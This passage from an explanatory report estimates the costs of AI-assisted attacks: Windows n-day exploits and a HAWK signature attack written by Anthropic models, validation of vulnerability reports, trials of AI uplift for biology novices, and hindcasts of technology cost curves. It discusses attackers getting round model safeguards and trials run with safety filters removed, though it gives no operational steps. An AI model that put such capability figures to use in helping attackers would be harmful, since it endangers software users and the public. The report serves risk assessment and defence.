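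### What a working exploit costs

Two months later, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured that next step in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026). They gave AI models 21 security patches for Windows from January and February 2026, along with the information an attacker would have had on the day of release. The flaws were therefore n-days, and each patch showed roughly where the flaw was. The models first had to crash an unpatched machine, then write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of it. An automated grader reran each attempt on a fresh machine.

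| What Mythos Preview produced | Successes out of 21 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash | 18 | $2,200 | about $120 |
| A working exploit | 8 | $15,700 | about $2,000 |

An exploit therefore cost about 16 times as much as a crash. The two are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a Windows exploit, but that was the time to the first crash.

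Claude Opus 4.8, the next-best model, crashed 15 of the 21 but produced no working exploit, so its cost per exploit in this test is undefined at any token price. A cost curve for a task can begin only once some model can do the task.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, the two successes also cost about $2,000 each, but they were crude and worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. The Windows exploits worked against the system's own defences. The cost per exploit stayed the same while the exploits improved, but the targets are too different to calculate a quality-adjusted price. In another test, Anthropic reported that developing one Linux exploit from a publicly reported flaw took under $1,000 and half a day.

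The tests in the June paper suggest that expertise in writing exploits has become a much weaker constraint on exploiting newly patched flaws. The paper's conclusion that the binding constraint "is now just a few thousand dollars and API access" is too strong, even by the paper's own account. Attackers still have to find unpatched machines, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection. The Windows exploits also help only someone who can already run programs on the machine.

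### A $100,000 attack on a signature scheme

The most expensive of these experiments looked for a flaw in mathematics rather than in code. Its target was HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

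The expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK in real products.

One success is a poor basis for estimating the average cost of finding a weakness like this. If each success came with failed attempts on four other schemes, at the same cost per scheme, the average would be $500,000. Anthropic describes the HAWK result as one of the two strongest attacks it has found, so the typical result is probably worse value for money.

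The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It also cost about $100,000, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Anthropic estimates that checking it and writing the paper took several hundred hours. At $100 to $250 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000 to $75,000. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

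### The cost of a confirmed finding

Pesoli and colleagues include checking in a simple formula:

cost per finding = (generation cost + validation cost) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed)

Generation means producing candidate reports, and validation means reproducing them and removing duplicates. In their main example, Opus 4.6 sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports, of which 22 turned out to be security vulnerabilities. The full cost is not public, so they try a range of assumptions. Suppose the AI runs cost $10,000, and an expert paid $150 an hour spends an hour on each report, which adds $16,800:

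cost per finding = ($10,000 + $16,800) ÷ (112 × 19.6%) ≈ $1,220

If the AI runs were ten times cheaper, the cost per finding would fall by only a third, to about $810. Doubling the share confirmed instead would halve the cost to $610. The cost per finding ranges from about $480 to $3,500 at the extremes of Pesoli and colleagues' assumptions.

The cost also depends on what counts as confirmed. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports were true positives. The counts of 112 and 22 can both be right, because a real programming mistake is not always a security vulnerability. Dividing by 112 instead of 22 would lower the cost from $1,220 to about $240.

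The person who sends a vulnerability report often doesn't pay for checking it, and a chatbot can write a false one for almost nothing. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, complained about a flood of AI-generated "slop". About 5% of the security reports curl had received that year were genuine. Three or four people looked at each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. If three people spend an hour each on every report, curl's team spends 60 hours for each genuine flaw, which would cost $9,000 at $150 an hour.

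Better use of AI can greatly reduce this problem. A few months later, Stenberg praised a batch of AI-assisted reports from another researcher that led to dozens of fixes. Software can also confirm some kinds of flaws automatically. Carlini and colleagues used such a tool in their FFmpeg search and had not yet seen a false positive. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user see a file, are harder to confirm because the program doesn't crash.

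Checking findings is less work for attackers than for defenders. In the smart-contract test, a simulated account balance showed whether an exploit had worked, and in the Windows test a script did. An attacker can discard failures the same way and doesn't have to persuade a maintainer that the flaw matters. Including the cost of human checking therefore raises the defender's cost per finding more than the attacker's, although an attacker may have to spend more to make an exploit reliable and hard to detect.

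### Tokens and their price

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that averages about four characters in English. The model's part of the bill is therefore:

model cost per success = tokens per success × price per token

The SCONE-bench paper estimates how many tokens four generations of Anthropic's models needed for a successful exploit. It reports that the number fell by 70.2% over about six months in one place and by 65.8% in another, and by an average of 22% per generation, or about every two months. These figures don't quite agree and imply halving times from 3.4 to 5.6 months.

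Over the same period, Anthropic's list price for output tokens fell from $75 per million for Claude Opus 4 to $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. Using 30% as many tokens at a third of the price cuts the model cost of a successful run by 90%, and the two factors contribute roughly equally. This calculation covers only successful runs. In a search like the scan of 2,849 contracts, the cost per flaw would also depend on how many tokens the model used on contracts where it found none.

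The research group Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price per token of matching a given test score with an AI model was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. At those rates, the price halves in between about five weeks and four months. Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because they use so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading.

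The slower decline in *The Price of Progress*, which counts the cost of running the whole test, means that the cost halves about every four to five months. The paper estimates that better algorithms alone, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies, cut the cost by a factor of about three each year. No comparable series exists for the discovery of software flaws, and the spread in Epoch's results suggests that a rate from a science or mathematics test may not apply to that work.

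The newest models can still cost more per token. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. That is double the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Axios quotes the company as saying that customers get a "lower overall cost per task", which is true for a given task only if Fable 5 uses less than half as many tokens as an Opus model.

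According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, total spending rises as token prices fall, because people use more tokens. Buyers also move on to harder tasks. An older model could not have found the HAWK attack at any price, so the $100,000 bill is compatible with a rapid fall in the cost of everything older models could do.

Tokens are also only part of the cost of a search. In the DARPA final, they accounted for $82,000 (23%) of the $359,000 total, and most of the rest was spent on cloud computers.

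### Would an attacker get the same price?

The DARPA teams did not pay for their models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits. List prices may also be below cost, as DNA prices have often been, so the fall in prices could reverse. That matters less for an estimate of what an attack costs today, since attackers benefit from subsidised prices too.

Access to the models is a bigger difference. When Anthropic measured the $2,000 Windows exploits, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards on the public models it used for comparison. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos Preview's successor, can block requests about cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model. An attacker would have to get round the safeguards, steal access or use a less capable model, and the published costs don't account for any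 of this.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid the access problem because no company can refuse a request. They are some months behind the best closed models. The DARPA final provides little evidence about them, since only one of the seven teams used one. According to the website State of AI, AISLE, which sells AI-based flaw discovery, reproduced the discovery part of the Mythos results with older, cheaper public models. But rediscovering a published flaw is easier than finding a new one. Pesoli and colleagues warn that a system pointed at the right part of a program skips much of the search, which accounts for most of the cost.

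Cheap models seem further behind at writing exploits. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitGym, a test with 898 patched flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 within two hours each, while Opus 4.6 did so for 15. The gap may not last. A public OpenAI model helped XBOW build its Chrome exploit chain, and Anthropic reports that the public Claude Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, match or exceed Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests.

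Researchers also chose targets where success was likely or easy to verify. The DARPA organisers planted the flaws, and the Windows test began with patches that showed where to look. The OpenBSD search and the scan of new contracts are better evidence of what discovery costs, because nobody knew in advance what the models would find. But a company is more likely to publish a search that found something than one that cost $20,000 and found nothing. A published list of every search, including the failures, would correct for this bias.

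### Finding faster than fixing

Defenders can use the same tools at the same prices, and often have better access. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of the bugs fixed in one version of the browser. Pesoli and colleagues credit both the model and Mozilla's existing system for testing, sorting and releasing fixes. Many projects have no such system. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious ones before reporting them.

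Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for flaws gives a different result when maintainers can fix only a limited number of flaws. If a program has ten flaws, each side finds five, and the maintainers have time to fix only four, the attacker can expect to have 5 × (1 − 4 ÷ 10) = 3 usable flaws. If a cheaper tool then lets both sides find all ten, the attacker would have none left if the maintainers could fix everything. But if they can still fix only four, the attacker has six, twice as many as before, even though the maintainers found every flaw.

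AI can write fixes too, but people still need to check them. In the DARPA final, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Zhang and colleagues later gave two simpler AI agents a proof of each planted flaw and asked for a patch. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others broke something else. The more accurate agent used $120 of model time to produce 33 correct patches, or less than $4 each. Checking its patches took a person-week, which would cost $6,000 at $150 an hour and bring the total to about $185 per correct patch.

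More money for maintainers would relieve part of the bottleneck. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. At $150 an hour, the fund would pay for about 230,000 hours of work, or more than 100 people for a year.

Users then have to install the fix. Microsoft's automatic patching service for organisations is faster than most, but it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices it covers, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview crashed its first unpatched Windows machine in 31 minutes and produced all 18 crashes within six hours. Medical devices and industrial control systems often wait for scheduled maintenance, so they can stay vulnerable for much longer.

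## Trials of whether AI lowers the skill needed in biology

An AI system can search software for flaws on its own, so much of the cost of the search is the cost of running the system. Most laboratory experiments still need a person to carry them out, and the largest input may be the time that person spent learning how. Much of what they learned is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to explain how.

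Money is a poor measure of the skill needed in biology. DNA has a list price, but the experience that comes from many failed experiments requires hiring someone who has it or paying for years of training. Both are difficult for a group that has to stay secret. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a lot of money, and its biological programme still failed.

### The case against "de-skilling"

Synthetic biologists try to make living things as predictable to engineer as machines. Carlson and others argued that this would inevitably spread the necessary skills, and in 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described the field as a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris called this "de-skilling" story a myth, meaning a misleading assumption rather than a plain falsehood.

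Jefferson and colleagues take some of their evidence from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams build biological systems from standard DNA parts. Researchers who followed a few teams found that students with biological training did most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn it gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time to master the basics. Many of the standard parts didn't work reliably. Jefferson and colleagues add that aircraft makers also use standard parts, yet a member of the public still can't build an airliner. But some of the iGEM observations date from 2009, so they are weak evidence about today's kits.

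Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies past weapons programmes, found similar problems among professionals. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she describes a Soviet weapon that an institute in Russia designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory had detailed instructions and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff filled the gaps only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three more years of testing. She argues that some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one person, and tends to disappear when the team splits up.

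A price index for ingredients would not capture any of that delay. But the Soviet factory had to make a weapon in bulk. Someone who would settle for one crude success might need less of this knowledge, so the history of state programmes may overstate the barrier for them.

### What might replace experience

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

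They also cite iGEM, where about 7,500 students compete each year, as evidence that beginners learn quickly. Both readings of iGEM could be right, because students have professors to help them and a secret group would not. The underlying disagreement is over whether a harmful project needs expert judgement. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route needs only basic skills, while Ouagrham-Gormley says each stage from design to delivery needs its own expertise.

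Kits and outside services let people buy some of this skill. A laboratory that sends a difficult step to a specialist company pays for the company's tacit knowledge as part of the fee. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes an automated laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment. The user needed less experience, but other people still had to supply it by building and stocking the laboratory and dealing with some equipment failures. A service can also turn a customer away, as DNA suppliers do.

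An AI tutor would be harder to keep away from a malicious user, at least if the model's weights are public. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and they document three models from 2024 giving accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can succeed, but not how often, since people who try and fail attract less attention. Accurate guidance is useful only if the reader can follow it, and testing that requires a trial with people.

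### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest such trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, and without being taught how, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

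The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of people to finish with AI and 12% without it, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

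Other measures look better for AI. In a task that involved growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers added it after seeing how few people had finished, but it still makes a very large benefit from these AI models unlikely.

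The trial can't show what AI would do for someone starting from nothing, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It also didn't measure AI's effect on people with more training.

Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that AI helped so little partly because watching somebody work conveys tacit knowledge better than text does. Bad advice was another reason. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. Of the 56 people the original analysis counted as having requested the right materials, many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on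 stage was up to 41%, rather than the 21% that had made poor lab technique look like the main problem.

In the AI group, 60 people got far enough to request materials. If better advice had led all 60 to make the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even by this estimate, most of the 60 would have failed at the hands-on stage.

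A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results more favourable to AI, but they don't establish that it helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After two attempts, four with o1 and three with only the internet had succeeded. The first-attempt success rate was three times as high with o1, but a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 20, and staff had helped anyone who got stuck. In an earlier version of the set-up, a model with vision and speech repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

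### Written tests and plans on paper

AI has a much larger effect when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tests. Some participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

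On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Expert virologists averaged 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. The study also relied on just ten people for its written and multiple-choice tests, some participants had tested AI models before, and none of them did any laboratory work.

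On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49%, while beginners using AI scored 25%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to a post by a co-author of the Active Site trial for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57% on the virology test, against an expert average of 22%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests. These scores compare knowledge under exam conditions, so they can't show whether a model could help a person do the experts' laboratory work.

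AI companies have also tested whether their models help people plan. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic couldn't rule out a significant benefit from Claude Opus 4 and released it with stricter protections, according to a summary of the company's *System card* (2025).

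With groups this small, chance alone can produce large differences. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between the averages of two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

Later trials used biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. When they planned a virology procedure, those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of one mistake may be noise. No participant produced a complete procedure. In a separate trial that asked for plans for a catastrophe, graders found none that was both credible in practice and much better because of the model, according to *CB Threat Models*. Graders judge only the written plan, so they can miss a fatal error or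 reject a plan that would have worked.

### Turning a trial into a cost

A trial can supply either of two numbers for a cost estimate, the time that AI saves or the change in the share of people who finish:

saving = hours saved × wage

cost per success = cost per try ÷ share who finish

In an invented trial, beginners try to build a wooden chair. Each spends 40 hours at $20 an hour and uses $200 of wood, so an attempt costs $1,000. Without AI, 20% finish. AI multiplies that share by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 2.6, about as wide as the interval for Active Site's pooled estimate.

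| | Share who finish | Cost per finished chair |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | $5,000 |
| With AI, low end (× 0.75) | 15% | $6,667 |
| With AI, best estimate (× 1.4) | 28% | $3,571 |
| With AI, high end (× 2.6) | 52% | $1,923 |

The best estimate is a saving of 29%, but the interval runs from a 33% increase in cost to a 62% reduction. Reporting only the $3,571 would make the trial look far more informative than it was. The true range is even wider because the 20% is also an estimate.

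Suppose the people who finished with AI were also six hours faster, with an interval from two hours slower to 14 hours faster. At $20 an hour, that saves $120 per chair, with an interval from a $40 loss to a $280 gain. Timing only the finishers can hide a benefit, though. If AI helps weaker carpenters finish when they would otherwise have given up, their slow times may raise the AI group's average. Multiplying Active Site's six days by a wage wouldn't give the savings, because its participants were working on several tasks at once.

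The cost per chair is the average amount an employer would pay to get one finished chair by hiring one beginner after another. A person working alone can't count on succeeding through repeated attempts, since someone who fails for lack of skill may well fail again. For lone actors, the share who finish is more useful as an estimate of how many people are capable. In the actor-pool model, a change in that share would change the number of capable actors or their probability of success, while the cost of an attempt would stay almost the same.

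### Why test scores run ahead of the bench

Part of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory comes from using different units. The 4.16 from the computer trial is a ratio of odds, while Active Site's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify what a study measured. When 55% of people already succeed without help, as in the cell-growing task, help can multiply the success rate by at most 1.8. AI's advantage in that task, measured as a ratio of odds, was also about 1.8, still less than half that on the computer tests.

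Better models can't explain the rest, because the two trials used models from about the same period. A more likely explanation is that a test supplies a clear question, usually written by an expert, while a beginner at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes the related point that tests built from images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

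Laboratory work also involves a sequence of many steps, and even a model that answered every written question perfectly would prevent only the failures caused by bad advice, not those caused by a lack of hands-on practice. People who already have practical laboratory skills may therefore gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields, but the bench trials recruited only beginners. The trials also haven't tested the team knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley thinks matters most.

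### How quickly the results date

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore best read as evidence about mid-2025 models used by people with little practice.

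Anthropic has since changed its assessment, judging in mid-2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic also treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. In its review, MCNAIR asks the company to run more tests with human participants. Anthropic's judgements draw on expert opinion, planning trials and automated tests. A new laboratory trial could support them or suggest that they are too cautious.

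METR proposes running large trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. Counting the steps people complete, rather than how many people finish everything, would let trials detect smaller effects with fewer participants, but someone would have to work out how much partial progress matters.

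The result for people without AI should stay valid longer, since beginners' manual skills don't improve with each new model. Later trials could use it as a rough baseline if they kept the same tasks and recruited similar people. They would still need a new control group to be sure, and keeping AI away from that group is getting harder. Active Site already had to block the AI summaries that appear above search results.

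## Tests of how well cost curves predict

The standard test of a forecasting rule is hindcasting. Researchers make a forecast using only data up to some past year, then compare it with what happened. A curve that fits the earlier data well can still fail this test.

### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used yearly cost and production figures for 62 products, including chemicals, energy technologies and hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted six rules to the data up to a given year, forecast costs for the later years, and repeated this with other cutoff years. Moore's law predicts cost from the date alone, and Wright's law from cumulative output alone. Goddard's law uses annual output, on the theory that economies of scale bring costs down. The other three rules were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of simpler rules.

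Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A combination of the two fitted past data well, but its errors on data withheld from the fitting were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. It had overfitted because its extra parameter matched random variation that did not recur.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between products as between rules. Even a good rule left a lot of uncertainty. Applied to data ending in 2009, Moore's law predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

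### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large such errors should be. In their model, the natural logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks, or yearly volatility. In a random walk, a bad year has a permanent effect because the next year's change starts from the previous year's cost, whereas with an ordinary trend line the cost soon returns to the line.

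A forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds K² to the variance every year, or K² × τ over a horizon of τ years. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which adds K² × τ²/m. Together these give

variance of the error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With K = 0.2, m = 10 and τ = 10, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.89, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.89) in either direction. If the central forecast is $25, the actual cost should fall between about $10 and $61 roughly two times in three.

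Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast decline tends to precede another. The published correction adds a parameter θ for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next:

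variance ≈ K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

With their value of θ = 0.63, the range in the example widens from 2.4 times either way to 3.3 times, or about $8 to $82. K is also an estimate, which makes large errors more likely than a bell curve implies. Allowing for that, the 95% range is about 15 times either way, or $1.70 to $370.

The correction is partly ad hoc, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors they saw. Direct estimates from the individual series average about 0.25. Still, the errors shrank as they used more years of data, which suggests that old data remained useful.

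They also found that the costs that fell fastest were the most volatile. A straight-line fit gives K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of decline. The cost curves that worry people most are therefore likely to be the hardest to extrapolate.

### How DNA does

DNA sequencing was among the 53 series, but DNA synthesis was not. The sequencing record had 13 yearly points, a drift of −0.84 (a halving time of about ten months) and a K of 0.83. With these figures, the corrected formula gives a forecast of a 4,400-fold fall in cost over ten years, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 39-fold to 500,000-fold. The series ended in 2013, during the stall that Carlson blamed on a lack of competition.

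Carlson's prices allow a rough hindcast for synthesis. Genes cost $4.00 per base in 2003 and $0.39 in 2009, a decline of about 0.39 a year in logarithms. Somebody who extended that trend in 2009 would have forecast:

| Year | Forecast | Recorded price |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.056 | $0.15 |
| 2017 | $0.018 | $0.02 |
| 2026 | $0.0005 | $0.07 (lowest advertised) |

The forecast looks poor in 2014, excellent in 2017 and very poor in 2026, when it is too low by a factor of about 130. The 2017 result depends on Carlson's doubtful figure of $0.02. If K comes from the straight-line fit above, the corrected formula gives a one-standard-deviation range for 2026 of a factor of about 29 either way, so the miss is only about one and a half standard deviations. The formula would have shown that an error this large was plausible, but a range that wide is of little use for planning.

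### Experience curves and later tests

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) derived a similar error formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. It left out DNA sequencing for lack of production data. The Wright's law forecasts used the true future output, which a real forecaster would not know, but were still only slightly better than the Moore's law forecasts because output had mostly grown smoothly.

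Forecasting output is hard in itself. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% range for world solar generation in 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

Under the formula for Wright's law, uncertainty also increases if cumulative output starts growing faster. Suppose it grew at a steady rate for ten years and then twice as fast for the next ten. Ignoring autocorrelation, the range in the earlier example would widen from 2.4 times to 4.1 times. This could matter for drones or AI-designed genes, where output has recently jumped.

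Later tests have mostly covered energy and computing. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the actual counts from the next four years fell within its prediction range. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared old forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the ranges from statistical models included the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, but the central forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies.

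Farmer and Lafond had found a slight bias in the other direction at long horizons, where costs fell more slowly than forecast. The two results cover different technologies and periods, so a forecaster can't correct the bias by always adjusting forecasts in the same direction.

The latest test shows that a total cost can stop falling while part of it keeps getting cheaper. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of solar and wind power into components. The price of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm both fell by about 12% a year. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, did not fall, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. The forecast for wind power therefore levels off at around $35 per megawatt-hour, while the forecast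 for solar power falls to about $8 in 2050.

Baumgärtner and Farmer left out the most recent years of data and got statistically equivalent results. But they did not formally validate the worldwide part of their model, because they thought a test on two very short series would be meaningless.

### Faults that the error formula misses

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They chose these using the whole record, including the years they later held out to test the forecasts. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which 13 to drop, so the test measures how well the method works on technologies that did get cheaper. Risk writers make a similar selection when they cite DNA synthesis and leave out satellite imagery.

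The unit whose cost is tracked can also change. Nagy and colleagues accepted only series whose unit kept the same function, but Farmer and Lafond's data include televisions, which improved enormously. Farmer and Lafond expect that forecasts would be more accurate with consistent units.

Competition or subsidies can change a price without any change in production costs, but a very stable price may be the most misleading. If Twist's entry price stayed at $0.07 every year from 2020 to 2026, the estimated drift and volatility would both be zero. The formula would then forecast exactly $0.07 for every future year, with no margin of error, even though the company's production costs seem to be falling.

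Sudden breaks are a milder problem for the formula, because the test data contained some and the measured errors include their effects. But breaks in data on chemicals and consumer goods are a poor guide to how often a government will ask all satellite companies to stop selling images of a war.

Short records cause other problems besides a wide forecast range. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so a misprint in either one directly changes the forecast. Estimating the volatility requires at least two yearly changes, and the expected squared error is finite only with more than three. The record for the cost of a drone casualty has only two figures, so the formula can't give a range for it.

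Finally, nobody was trying to stop milk or transistors from getting cheaper, whereas defenders against drones and exploits respond more strongly as these threats become cheaper and more common. Because these responses follow from the trend, they are not random shocks. They will tend to push the cost of a successful attack above the forecast, which a symmetrical error range does not allow for.

The grades below are judgements about how badly each fault could distort a forecast from the existing records.

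| Fault | DNA synthesis | Satellite imagery | Drones | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen because it fell | Moderate: famous for its early decline | Minor: some prices hardly fell | Moderate: attention goes to one reported fall | Moderate: AI firms publish successful searches |
| Changed units | Moderate: faster delivery, fewer errors | Serious: sharper and more frequent images | Serious: figures mix hits, casualties and deaths | Serious: every target differs |
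| Price set by competition or subsidy | Serious: long history of sales below cost | Moderate: sellers' prices differ twofold | Moderate: export controls and middlemen | Serious: a few secretive buyers |
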